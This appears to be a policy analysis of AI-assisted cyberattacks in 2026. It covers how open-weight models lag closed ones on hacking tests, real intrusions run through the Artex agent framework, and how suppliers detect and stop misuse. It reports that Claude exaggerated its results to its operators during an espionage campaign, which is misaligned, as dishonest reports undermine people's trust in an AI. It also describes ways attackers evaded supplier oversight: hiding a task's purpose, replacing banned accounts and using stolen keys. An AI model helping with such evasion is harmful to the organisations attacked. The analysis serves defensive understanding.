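| Open-weight model | Tester | What the test covered | Similar closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | CAISI | Five domains | GPT-5 (August 2025) | About 8 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI | Short hacking tasks | Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 5 months |
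| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | CAISI | All domains tested | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | About 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Hacking | Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | About 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI | Short hacking tasks | Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | About 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI | Simulated networks | Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Just under 7 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (October 2026) | AISI | New simulated networks | Mythos 5 (June 2026) | About 4.5 months |

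Some of the spread arises because the tests covered different subjects. GLM-5.2 was closer to the leading models on hacking than it was overall, but K3.1 Pro lagged more on hacking. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison 2026) reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave K3.1 Pro 55 points on a general index. Only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, with 58, and GPT-6 Astra scored 53. K3.1 Pro hardly lags by that measure, but it never solved the Zero Energy network, which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra models solved in every run they completed.

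Results vary even within hacking. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that two security companies, Graphistry and Semgrep, found GLM-5.2 about as good as leading US models at investigating incidents and discovering flaws. In CAISI's tests, it scored 21% on ExploitBench, against 57% for Mythos Preview. Discovering a flaw and building an exploit for it are different tasks, so both findings can be right. Benchmarks can also hide a real difference between models when scores are near the maximum. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* gives this as one reason people at first underestimated Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.5 in developing exploits.

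The estimated lag can change by months depending on which closed model is used for comparison, since closed models are released only at intervals. Import AI (2026), a newsletter, places V4 Pro between Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 on AISI's short tasks. The lag is five months if V4 Pro is matched with Opus 4.5 and eight months, the same as CAISI's overall estimate, if it is matched with GPT-5.

The measured lag also depends on what counts as catching up. If a single success is enough, K3 was only about three months behind the first closed models in completing The Last Ones. But K3 succeeded in one of ten runs and Mythos Preview in three. A model with a true success rate of 30% would succeed at most once in ten runs about 15% of the time, so K3 might be as reliable as Mythos Preview or much less reliable. K3 did not achieve arbitrary code execution even once, which is stronger evidence that it had not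 caught up.

GLM-5.2's lag was longer on long tasks than on short ones. AISI puts less weight on the long tests because it has fewer of them. It also can't tell whether a stalled agent lacks the hacking skill for the next step or has lost track of its plan. The difference matters for misuse because a person using the agent could remind it of its plan more easily than he could supply expertise he lacks.

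Results depend on elicitation, the effort a tester makes to get the best out of a model. AISI did not tune its set-up for the open-weight models and thinks it probably underestimated them slightly. In CAISI's test, GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5 to 10% lower without a prompt that Z.ai had supplied. A determined attacker could spend weeks improving prompts and set-up.

The joint K3 test and AISI's December test make the lag look longer than it is for an attacker, because the closed models ran with safeguards switched off so that refusals would not hide their abilities. Ordinary customers cannot get those models without safeguards. Since a closed model may block an attacker's requests, an open-weight model with few effective restrictions may be more useful to him even if it is several months behind.

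### A steady lag with a rising level

AISI concluded in December that the lag had "broadly held" while the capability of openly available models had increased. The two findings are consistent. If the lag is L months,

open-weight capability now = closed capability L months ago

so when L stays the same, open-weight models improve as fast as closed models did L months earlier. Suppose the longest attack that a closed model can complete doubles in length every four months, and open-weight models are always four months behind. They then manage attacks half as long as the closed models do, this year and next. But after a year the attacks they can complete are eight times as long as at the start.

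An attacker needs only enough capability for a chosen target, so the level of open-weight capability is a better guide to what small attackers can do than its lag behind closed models. That level rose quickly in 2026. On The Last Ones, the best open-weight model's average rose from step 11 with GLM-5.2 to step 17 with K3, which came out a month later. In July, AISI cautioned that it could not predict from its results whether open-weight models would repeat the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in the spring. K3.1 Pro has since matched Mythos 5, which largely settles that question. According to Faisal, AISI considers it likely that open-weight models will reach today's closed frontier during 2027. If they do, anyone will be able to download a model that can break into a network like Zero Energy, in which expert reviewers had found no weakness.

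### Whether distillation explains the short lag

One proposed reason for the short lag is distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. This can save a developer much of the work of finding out how to teach a skill. Axios reported that researchers at Graphistry suggested Z.ai had distilled GLM-5.2 from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Z.ai did not respond to Axios's request for comment. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the US science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of using outputs from Anthropic's Fable model to improve K3.

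The Decoder sees some support for the accusation in K3's test results. K3 did well on general benchmarks and poorly on hacking, as one would expect if Moonshot had trained it mostly on Claude's answers about general knowledge and programming. But the same pattern would appear if Moonshot had done little training on hacking. The weakness in hacking also didn't last, as K3.1 Pro, which uses the same base model, had caught up with Mythos 5 on simulated networks within about three months.

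The developers offer a different explanation. Maier reports that Moonshot attributes K3.1 Pro's gains to much more reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of task. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and learns from success and failure. Z.ai, quoted in noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), says that all of GLM-5.3's gains over GLM-5.2 came from post-training, the stage after a model has learned from a large body of general text. This does not rule out distillation, because developers can use another model's outputs in post-training. Kratsios also alleged that Moonshot had access to advanced Nvidia chips covered by US export controls. Extra computing power would have helped with or without distillation.

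There is too little public evidence to show how much of the progress came from each source, but the answer affects how long the lag will last. If open-weight developers depend on distillation, incumbents could slow them down by detecting bulk copying or limiting access to their newest models. These measures would do little to slow a developer that can generate its own training tasks and has enough chips to train on them.

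### What the tests leave out

The institutes concluded only from K3's one complete run that the model can attack small, poorly defended company systems on its own when told to and given initial access to the network. The Last Ones has no staff watching for intruders, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off an alarm, and its designers built in a route to the end. The Doing Life networks are better protected, but they also have a built-in route, and nobody responds to the attack.

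These omissions make cheap models in particular look more capable than they are, because repeated attempts carry no risk of discovery in a simulation. But the institutes tested agents working alone, whereas a criminal could step in whenever his agent got stuck. The scores therefore probably overstate the danger to well-monitored organisations, but may understate what an agent and a skilled person could do together to an organisation that neglects its security.

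AISI's hacking tests and CAISI's science tests do not show how far open-weight models trail the leading closed models in helping with biological weapons. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other fields from its hacking results. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 scored 91% on the science exam GPQA Diamond and Mythos Preview scored 93%, but a multiple-choice exam cannot show whether a model could guide someone through laboratory work. CAISI also asked GLM-5.2 sensitive biological questions and recorded how often it answered and in how much detail, but did not check the answers for accuracy.

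The tests also provide little evidence about attacks on essential services. The Last Ones and Doing Life represent company networks, and the worst an intruder can do in them is take control of computers and steal data. To cause a catastrophe through a power grid, an attacker would also have to understand its industrial equipment, disrupt many sites and keep engineers from restoring supply.

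## Artex and the use of cheap models in real cyberattacks

In the autumn of 2026, attackers used cheap models, often through a free program called Artex, against real networks whose owners were trying to keep them out. The simulated networks in the earlier British and American tests had nobody on duty to notice an intruder.

Artex is a framework for penetration testing, which means finding a system's weaknesses by attacking it with the owner's permission. It has no language model of its own. Cox (2026), in *‘The Code Is Already Copied Everywhere’*, explains that the user connects a model from any developer, and Artex then runs a group of agents that specialise in different parts of the work. People still choose the targets and supervise the agents, according to ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026).

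### Release, withdrawal and spread

A developer with the username Autumn-27 published the code for Artex on GitHub in July 2026. The Wall Street Journal has identified the developer as Li Puhua, a Chinese engineer. By August, attackers were using the program against companies and governments. On 8 October the developer stopped publishing the code and posted a statement that Artex was for learning, research and authorised testing. By then others had copied it more than 12,000 times, according to a Canadian government figure in YAC News' *AI tool ARTEX hacked GitLab in 35 minutes, Dutch NCSC says* (2026).

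Cox found several people still offering Artex for download in November. Hays Post's *FBI warning* (2026), which reprints an FBI alert of 13 November, also lists modified versions and a paid one, Artex Pro. So withdrawing a popular program is no more effective than withdrawing an open-weight model.

In early November, Lake (2026) reported in *ARTEX* that the security company Censys had found 1,465 machines running Artex with control panels exposed to the open internet. The FBI's alert, citing Censys, put the figure at over 1,600. ThreatRoundup described a separate count of 8,427 exposed panels between June and 24 November, of which 7,596 (90%) were first seen after the developer withdrew the code. That count includes every panel seen over almost six months, whereas Censys counted those online at about the same time. Both counts can include researchers and legitimate testers, and both miss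 anyone who hid the panel, so neither gives the number of attackers.

On 5 December the FBI widened its warning from Artex to all tools of this kind. *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that campaigns using such tools have targeted government, law enforcement and critical infrastructure since at least October. The FBI's notice uses the term "super intelligence", which is simply what US agencies now call AI. It does not name any victims. *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) adds that CISA, the US agency that helps defend civilian networks, has responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools.

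### Known victims and attackers

Some of the attackers wanted money, and in South Korea they stole personal data on about 67,000 people from financial institutions. TechSpot's *FBI says hackers are using an autonomous AI tool* (2026) attributes those breaches largely to weak security, such as logins that required only a password. Barracuda, a security company, said that criminals got into its systems with an unrevoked credential for a former supplier's service. It replaced all its customers' credentials because it could not rule out that the criminals had reached those too. *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (Greig, 2026) reports that attacks on Japanese and South Korean financial institutions caused national scandals in both countries.

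Microsoft blamed Chinese state-backed hackers for an attack on ConnectWise, which makes software for managing other companies' computers. TechSpot reports that the hackers then reached the cloud systems of at least 2,250 ConnectWise customers. In its alert, the FBI mentions only attempted sign-ins at that many customers, so fewer may have been breached.

China-linked hackers may also have used Artex against the US government. *China-linked hackers used Artex to breach CIA and FBI systems* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a New York Times report on breaches of systems used by the CIA, the FBI and the Agriculture Department. US officials considered hackers tied to China the most likely culprits. The Times reported that it was unclear how significant the breaches were.

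The European Commission's attackers remain unidentified. The Commission detected the first signs of the attack on 22 October, and the attack reportedly disrupted payroll, leave requests and other personnel services for more than ten days. Some of that disruption may have come from the Commission taking services offline as a precaution. *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool* (Martin, 2026) reports that investigators found no evidence of a broad breach of staff data and knew of no ransom demand. The Commission called the attack AI-generated but did not name the tool, which Politico reported was Artex.

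State-backed groups are the suspects in several of the most serious cases, which weakens the argument that Artex shifts power to small attackers. But the known cases are a skewed sample, because investigators work harder to find out who broke into the CIA than who broke into an online shop. State-backed groups may therefore look more prominent than they are. The FBI says that both criminals and states use Artex, but not which use it more. The best evidence about attackers without government support comes from Barracuda and South Korea, although an organised criminal group may have far more skill than an amateur.

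### Why attackers chose DeepSeek

The FBI examined Artex installations that attackers controlled and found mostly Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's Flash family. Greig reports that the FBI said DeepSeek was popular because its models were capable enough, were relatively cheap, and had no observable guardrails against this use.

This is consistent with attackers choosing the cheapest adequate model. They could have connected Artex to a Claude or GPT model, or to GLM-5.3, a stronger open-weight model. Most of the attackers whose installations the FBI saw did not use the best model available to them, so the date when open-weight models catch up with a leading closed model is a poor guide to when attacks will begin.

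The FBI's explanation is harder to test than its finding, because DeepSeek's models combine all three qualities. A simpler reason may be that many of the known users are Chinese, and a Chinese service may be the easiest for them to buy. The sample is also biased, because investigators could examine only the installations they found, and more careful attackers may prefer other models.

Hosting companies rent out DeepSeek's models, so their popularity doesn't mean that attackers ran private copies. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) mentions illegal resellers of model access alongside cheap open models, and Amazon found attackers who used stolen keys to access AI. A supplier may therefore have been able to notice some of this activity.

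### The rise in attacks since September

AI-assisted attacks increased quickly. On 22 September, Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers had been issuing patches at record rates since June, but that attacks had not risen to match. Two months later, three officials described a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September in the NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026). The Dutch government's cybersecurity centre, also called the NCSC, reported on 27 November that attackers were already using AI tools in most incidents.

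There are fewer figures than official statements. Kobie (2026), in *Security companies are turning away would-be clients because they lack the capacity*, describes a Reuters survey of 16 security firms in which breaches had risen by 30% to 100% since the previous year. Some firms had turned victims away because they lacked staff. These firms profit from concern about attacks, and they did not all agree about the strain on their capacity.

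None of these figures isolates the effect of AI. The timing is consistent with such an effect, since attackers adopted Artex in August and the reported rise began in September. However, Artex often leaves recognisable traces, such as its own name in file names, so investigators can identify AI-assisted attacks more easily than before. This could inflate the number of attacks attributed to AI, though not the total number of breaches.

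The size of the rise in total breaches suggests that cheap tools have added attacks to those already happening. If attackers had merely switched from incumbents' models to DeepSeek, the total would have stayed about the same. Misuse therefore seems to have grown and not just moved, but more attacks of the same kind do not mean a higher risk of catastrophe.

### Low skill, low cost and many targets

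The FBI says that Artex lets people with minimal technical expertise run complex operations against several targets at once. Eric Loui of the security company CrowdStrike described an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina that is consistent with this claim. Johnson (2026), in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, reports that the attacker named the target and asked for a way in, with no guidance on how to find one. The agent found one after 90 minutes. The attack required little skill, but the attacker could still have been an expert, because experts who trust a tool also give it short instructions.

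The Dutch NCSC measured the cost of an attack with Artex. It connected Artex to a version of GLM-5.3 without safety restrictions, accessed through an outside provider, and told the program to deface two targets on isolated machines. One was a server running a two-month-old release of GitLab, software that organisations use to store their code. Artex took over that server in about 35 minutes for roughly €2 of AI processing. The other target, a training site with deliberate flaws, took about a minute and less than €0.20.

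These figures are very low, but they come from easy conditions. The GitLab release had publicly known weaknesses. Artex had difficulty identifying the exact release, and the 35 minutes exclude the time before it had the version number. The Dutch NCSC tested one release of Artex with one model, and its figures cover only the AI processing, not the operator's time or equipment. A price of €2 is plausible for one outdated server but is a poor guide to the cost of breaking into a whole organisation. Kimi K3.1 Pro's successful runs against one of AISI's simulated company networks cost about $42 each.

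Cheap automation has its largest effect on the number of targets. Amazon's investigators concluded that tools like Artex let smaller groups run several intrusions at once, on a scale they could not manage before. The expected number of victims is

victims = targets tried × chance of success at each target

Suppose a human team tries ten organisations a month and gets into 20% of them, for a total of two victims. If the same team directs agents at 1,000 organisations a month and they get into only 2%, it has 20 victims. The team has ten times as many victims, although the agents are ten times less likely to succeed at any one target. Attacks could therefore rise sharply even though the Dutch NCSC describes results in real attacks as mixed.

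Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, quotes the British NCSC as saying both that the tools offer attackers no new capability and that they contribute to "an uplift in capability". These statements seem to conflict, but both can be true because the agents use methods that attackers already had, but work faster, search more thoroughly and cost little to run. Of the four factors in misuse risk, the evidence suggests an increase in attempts by each attacker, and perhaps in the number of attackers. It provides little evidence on whether each attack does more harm.

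### Noisy attacks on familiar weaknesses

The British NCSC says it has seen attackers exploit only known weaknesses, and that good security practice would prevent nearly all of the attacks. It adds that the tools make so many attempts that defenders can easily detect them. Joe Lin, who runs an American company that develops offensive cyber tools, says that attackers who use Artex give up stealth and depth for speed. This suggests that organisations with good security practices face less danger than you would expect from the number of attacks.

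But a noisy attack is easier to stop only if someone checks the alerts in time. On 21 September an attacker broke into the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure, a largely volunteer group that warns others about security holes. Investigators concluded that the attacker was probably using Artex. The institute's monitoring raised an alarm about 15 minutes after the break-in, but a volunteer first looked at it more than seven hours later. The attacker stayed inside for over a day. The FBI says that some Artex intrusions go from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours, so this attacker could have gained that access before anyone read the alarm.

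The same attack is an exception to the rule about familiar weaknesses, because the intruder used two previously unknown flaws in the institute's helpdesk software. A person could have found them and supplied them to the program, or the agents could have discovered them during the attack. Only discovery by the agents would show a cheap model doing work that once required an expert researcher.

Knowing that an attack was preventable is also little reassurance when few organisations take the precautions. Richard Horne, head of the British NCSC, has argued that AI makes attacks more dangerous because attackers can now find and exploit, at scale, weaknesses that organisations used to tolerate. An old server was fairly safe while attackers had to choose where to spend their time, but it becomes a target once an attempt costs a couple of euros.

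Attacks that use cheap models may lead to better defences. Rob Joyce, a former director of cybersecurity at the US National Security Agency, compares the coming years to a forest fire, which does great damage but also clears the undergrowth that feeds fires. Organisations that survive an attack, or repair their systems in fear of one, will be harder to attack afterwards. But Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects attackers to keep the advantage in the short term, since automated defences are not yet mature enough to rely on.

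### The framework, the model and the price

An Artex attack depends on a framework that directs the agents, a model that decides what they do, and a price low enough for the attacker to keep them running. Each probably contributed to the autumn's attacks, but the evidence does not show how much.

Loui argues that a good framework can turn even an older, easily available model like DeepSeek's into a powerful tool. This would explain why attacks rose even though many attackers were using models well below the best. Attackers did not need Artex itself, though. UT Austin RSOC's *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own* describes a campaign, made public on 30 July, in which a Chinese-speaking attacker combined DeepSeek with a different free framework. After one instruction from its operator, the agent picked new targets itself. The British NCSC names five frameworks besides Artex and expects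 tools to come and go, so suppressing one would achieve little.

Evidence that the model matters comes mainly from simulations. In AISI's tests on The Last Ones, the best closed models got more than twice as far as GLM-5.2. A framework cannot make up for every skill a model lacks. But GLM-5.3 came out in August, within weeks of Artex, so we can't tell from the timing whether attackers benefited more from better models or from a better way of using them. A fair test would run several models against the same targets, each with Artex and with a simpler framework. The Dutch test covered only one of those combinations.

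The effect of price depends on how many organisations the attacker tries to attack. On tasks that both models solved, GLM-5.2 cost AISI about 40% as much as Claude Opus 4.6. At that ratio, the €2 attack on the GitLab server would have cost about €5 with Opus, a difference too small to deter an attacker. A further 13-fold fall in price would save the attacker less than €2.

Price matters much more in a large campaign. If an attacker used a cheap model to target 5,000 organisations at €2 each, the campaign would cost €10,000. On tasks that both models solved, AISI paid about 45 times as much for Opus 4.5 as for DeepSeek V4 Pro. At that ratio, the same campaign would cost about €450,000 with the more expensive model, which few small attackers could afford. Attackers with stolen API keys avoid the cost, so cheap models make the most difference to those who pay for their own usage and want many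 victims.

Weak guardrails may have mattered to attackers as much as price. GPT-5.4 mini, an inexpensive closed model, matched V4 Pro in CAISI's tests at a similar cost. If attackers had chosen on price alone, more of them might have used models like it, so their preference for DeepSeek suggests that guardrails or ease of access also influenced their choice. This inference is tentative, because the Flash models may be cheaper than V4 Pro and attackers may judge capability differently from CAISI.

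### What a catastrophic attack would require

The known Artex attacks stole data, exposed credentials and disrupted office systems, but none was a catastrophe. In mid-November, a series of outages hit Microsoft services, several large American banks and air travel across the United States. *What is ARTEX?* (Stanton, 2026) reported at the time that no evidence linked the outages to Artex, and officials have since attributed most of them to technical faults. Johnson reports that some appear to have come from the rush to patch flaws that AI had discovered, which would not be misuse.

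An attacker who wants money or data can try thousands of organisations and accept a low success rate, but one who wants to bring down a power supply must break into particular operators, probably several at once. If agents have a 2% chance of breaking into each of five operators, and the chances are independent, they will get into all five about three times in a billion. If the chance for each is 60%, they will get into all five about 8% of the time. A catastrophic attack therefore needs agents that are reliable against well-defended targets.

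A shared supplier could make the task much easier, because the chances of breaching each operator are no longer independent. If several operators of essential services depend on the same software or contractor, one successful intrusion could expose them all. The attack on ConnectWise, for example, gave the hackers a route towards more than 2,250 other organisations. The security of a few common suppliers may therefore matter more to the risk of catastrophe than the total number of Artex attacks.

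The claim that basic precautions prevent nearly all attacks would also have to stop being true. Patches do not protect against flaws that nobody has found, and the strongest closed models can now find a way through a network with no planted weakness. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that the British NCSC called this result "a significant step up in cyber capability". When open-weight models can do the same, users of a framework like Artex could adopt them immediately, since they can connect any model they like. The NCSC also warns that future frameworks may be stealthier, which would remove the advantage defenders get from detecting attacks early.

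An attacker who gets into a power company's network still has to disrupt its industrial equipment long enough to do lasting harm. The European Commission's staff managed for more than ten days without some personnel services, but losing power or clean water for that long would be far more dangerous.

Some attackers are already trying to reach such equipment. PC Gamer's *This is not a theoretical risk it is an active threat* describes a warning from US agencies about AI-assisted attacks on critical infrastructure. Cynthia Kaiser, a former FBI cyber official, suspects Iran-affiliated groups of carrying out recent attacks on industrial controllers at water systems. *Cyber chief* (2026), from the British NCSC, reports that the agency's head expects AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years.

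If Kaiser is right, the attackers closest to causing this kind of harm have government support, so their use of AI adds to the danger but does not show that the danger has shifted to small actors. Most criminals who use Artex have little reason to cause such harm, because they make their money from victims who can still pay. The danger from small attackers would come from a group that wants destruction for its own sake, and cheap models would have to give that group a working knowledge of industrial equipment as well as network access.

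## Misuse of hosted models and what suppliers can see

Attackers who rent a model leave records with the company that runs it, so the company has a chance to notice and stop misuse. Many Artex users chose DeepSeek's largely unguarded models, but other attackers have run long campaigns through services that try to keep them out. How well such services succeed depends on their oversight reach, or how much of a model's use its supplier can see, limit or stop.

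### Two campaigns run through Claude Code

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can write software and run commands on a computer. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using it for espionage, and later concluded that the Chinese state sponsored the group. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted about 30 organisations and broke into a handful of them. The targets included technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

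Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from surveying a network to attacking it. In one sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours and its human operator for two to ten minutes. But Claude exaggerated its results, so the operators had to check them. It reported login details that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries.

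Each request looked legitimate on its own because the group had hidden the purpose of the work, but the sustained activity eventually triggered detection. At its peak, the group was making several requests a second, far more than people could have made by hand. Anthropic then spent ten days mapping the operation. It banned accounts as it found them, warned affected organisations and worked with the authorities.

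By then the group had stolen data, and Anthropic found signs that the group had passed its access to other teams. Banning a Claude account does not remove an intruder from a victim's network, so the victims depended on the warning.

The extortion case, disclosed three months earlier, involved a single criminal. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a campaign that may have affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions. The criminal stole personal and financial records and threatened to publish them, usually demanding between $75,000 and $500,000. The criminal used Claude to help decide which data to take and to analyse victims' finances to set the ransoms.

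Anthropic did not disclose how it noticed this campaign or whether any victim paid. It banned the accounts, shared technical details with partners and began building an automated classifier to screen for this kind of activity. As in the espionage case, the company acted only after the thefts had begun.

The extortion case is the better evidence that hosted models help small attackers, since one person did what would normally take a team. It is weaker evidence that the models replace skill, because the criminal had given Claude a written guide to preferred methods, which suggests some experience.

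### The threat reports of 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. A French-speaking activist working alone targeted 42 organisations connected with European politics and got into at least 14. Criminals linked to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, took more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, including millions of payment card records. Another of the group's affiliates broke into a software supplier and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers.

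Some of the cases involved finding flaws as well as exploiting known ones. A Chinese-speaking espionage group, two of whose operators were undergraduates, had agents searching security products for flaws around the clock, and one of its workflows produced more than a dozen possible new flaws in a month. This is stronger evidence that agents can find flaws for attackers than the Dutch break-in, where a person might have supplied them. However, the group used Claude, not a cheap alternative.

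The cases in Anthropic's report do not fully justify its conclusion that AI has given criminals and activists the same capabilities as states, so that intent now separates them more than sophistication does. A Russian espionage group that used Claude targeted more than 20 organisations, including defence and intelligence bodies, and rebuilt its tools automatically whenever security software recognised them. The activist, who also used Claude, mostly broke into the websites and databases of political organisations, which were far easier targets.

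The cases show small attackers gaining capability from a large developer's service, so the resulting risk still arises through the largest developers' services. Misuse by small attackers can therefore grow quickly without risk shifting away from those developers.

Other security researchers have seen similar activity. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026) found that several criminal operations had used Claude Code in campaigns lasting weeks. This supports Anthropic's account, but suggests that its safeguards can take a long time to stop an attacker. In November, McCarthy and Ramati of the security company Wiz described "explosive growth" in successful attacks by AI agents over the previous three weeks (*Agentic Attacks*, 2026). They cited a report from Google's threat intelligence group, which judged that such activity had crossed a significant threshold.

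Published cases are a poor guide to how much misuse involves incumbents' models and how much involves open-weight models. An incumbent can search its own records and publish what it finds, but misuse of a privately run model becomes known only if a victim or an investigator discovers it. More reports about Claude could mean more misuse, better detection, or greater willingness to publish.

None of these cases was a catastrophe. The case closest to physical harm was at an energy company, where intruders claimed they could control the current to electric-car chargers in customers' homes. Anthropic did not confirm the claim. It found that people had directed every step in several of the most serious break-ins, so how much an agent does alone is a poor measure of the harm.

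### How suppliers detect and stop misuse

Suppliers have six main means of oversight, and most of them depend on knowing who is using the model.

**Accounts and identity checks.** An account links a person's requests to each other and to a payment method and location. Checking identity documents makes it harder to return under another name. Anthropic can require a check when it sees signs of abuse, such as resale or use from a country it does not serve, and it bans accounts that fail. Checking everyone would catch more abusers but inconvenience many honest customers. Determined criminals can also get around checks. One group in Anthropic's report captured people's completed identity checks and used them on other services.

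A classifier is usually a smaller model that checks users' requests, the main model's answers, or both, and blocks or flags anything that looks dangerous. It works best when the content itself shows the danger. In May 2026, Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research, planned for a military institute, could have made a virus spread more easily.

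A classifier is much less effective when the harm lies outside the conversation. A Chinese app studio used Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people on dating apps, who talked to at least 25,000 users in two weeks. The studio told its users that everyone on the apps was human, but the conversations looked like ordinary role-play and contained no sign of that deception.

When misuse is rare, most of the conversations a classifier flags can be innocent. Suppose one conversation in 100,000 is malicious, and a classifier catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. In ten million conversations, it would flag 90 malicious ones and about 10,000 innocent ones, so fewer than one flag in a hundred would be correct. A supplier might accept that error rate for biological weapons and block every flagged request, but it would lose customers if it did the same for ordinary programming.

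**Review of usage patterns.** Investigators can look at the timing and sequence of requests, or at many accounts that share the same equipment. This can expose an attack made up of harmless-looking tasks, as in the espionage case. It works best when the supplier keeps records, but some business customers have agreements under which the supplier stores none of their content. The platform behind the blocked grant application used a service with such an agreement to hide its customers' requests. Ending these agreements would improve oversight, but it would also take secrecy away from customers with good reasons for it.

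Outsiders can point investigators to patterns they have missed. In 2025, Anthropic followed up on public reporting and found many accounts belonging to North Korean workers in fraudulent remote jobs. It also found a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from researchers studying the group behind it.

A supplier can ban a user immediately. Anthropic has analysed 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. But banned accounts are easy to replace. The operator of the biology platform regained access within days. When Anthropic banned nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts that it linked to the Chinese technology company Alibaba, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool of accounts.

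The value of a ban therefore depends on how fast the supplier detects each new account. If an attacker uses an account for ten days before it is banned and needs two days to return, the attacker has access 83% of the time. If the supplier bans the account after one day, that share falls to 33%. Making it harder to return would also help, which is one argument for identity checks.

**Restricted tiers.** A supplier can reserve its most dangerous capabilities for users it has vetted. Anthropic argues that this is the only safe way to offer the strongest biological capabilities, because a vaccine researcher and a weapons researcher may ask the same questions and a classifier cannot reliably tell them apart. The company found no hacking through its strongest models, Fable and Mythos, in the period its 2026 report covers. That is encouraging, but attackers could do a lot with the less restricted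 Opus and Sonnet models, and the first Mythos model appeared only partway through the period.

Restricted access also gives attackers something to steal. One Russian-speaking criminal attacked about 30 AI companies in four days and tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model, all of which failed.

**Warnings to others.** A supplier that finds an attack can warn the victims, other AI companies and governments. A warning can still help when a ban comes too late, and it can help another supplier recognize the attacker if they switch. Warnings also give governments intelligence they would otherwise lack, because people reveal their plans to a model before acting on them.

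### Oversight reach at five kinds of supplier

A supplier's means of oversight depend on its place between the model's developer and the final user. The table compares five arrangements, and its last column covers a small firm in that position, or a private user.

| Arrangement | What the supplier can see | What it inherits | What it must build | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbent's own service | Accounts, payments, requests and answers, except content it has agreed not to store | Nothing, because it trains and runs the model itself | All six means of oversight | Does not apply to a small firm |
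| Startup built on an incumbent's model | Its own customers and their requests | The model's refusals, plus the incumbent's classifiers and bans | Customer accounts, protection of its access keys, and bans for individual customers | Fairly low |
| Newer developer's own service | As much as an incumbent can | Nothing, if it trains its own model | All six means of oversight | High, with fewer customers to share it |
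| Company hosting open-weight models | Accounts and traffic, plus content if it runs the model and keeps records | Whatever refusals remain in the weights | Identity checks, classifiers, reviews and bans | High for a business that competes on price |
| User running a model privately | Everything, but no outside supplier sees the model's use | Whatever refusals remain in the weights | Nothing, unless the user chooses to | None for an attacker |

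A startup built on an incumbent's model has the easiest task, but while it knows its customers, the incumbent may see thousands of people's requests arriving through one account. If one of those people is an attacker, the incumbent can block individual requests or ban the startup, which would cut off all the other customers. To ban only the attacker, it needs the startup's help. The startup could make this possible without revealing anyone's name by attaching a different code to each customer's requests.

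Newer developers can see as much on their own services as the incumbents can on theirs. Whether they use that ability depends on their policies, their staff and the laws that apply to them. A hosting company that runs the model for its customers can screen their requests, but one that rents out bare machines may see little beyond how much computing its customers use. Several hosts can offer the same open-weight model, so an attacker can look for the one with the weakest checks.

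Protection is weakest in the last two rows, because users can remove the safeguards in downloaded weights. A host can still add a classifier outside the model that its customers cannot remove, but nobody can impose one on someone who runs the model privately.

Only some oversight costs rise with the size of the service. A classifier adds a small cost to every request, so a firm with few customers pays little for it. But even a small service needs an investigator who can recognise an attack and knows whom to warn. If a team of three costs $600,000 a year, that is 12% of revenue for a firm that earns $5 million and 0.006% for one that earns $10 billion.

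A small firm also has fewer cases of misuse to learn from. At the rate of one malicious conversation in 100,000, a service with a million conversations a year would have ten malicious ones, too few to reveal many patterns. Shared classifiers and warnings from larger firms would reduce both disadvantages. Without them, oversight is likely to weaken as use spreads from a few large services to many small ones, even if every firm means well.

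### Stolen and resold access

An incumbent's account controls also fail when an attacker uses someone else's account. Customers' software connects to a model with an API key, a code that identifies the customer for billing. Anthropic points out that an attacker can resell a stolen key, or use it for computing that the victim pays for and activity that appears to come from the victim. The activist who attacked European political groups worked for a month using only stolen keys. Criminals linked to ShinyHunters used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Anthropic says the thieves took these keys from its customers and did not break into Anthropic's systems.

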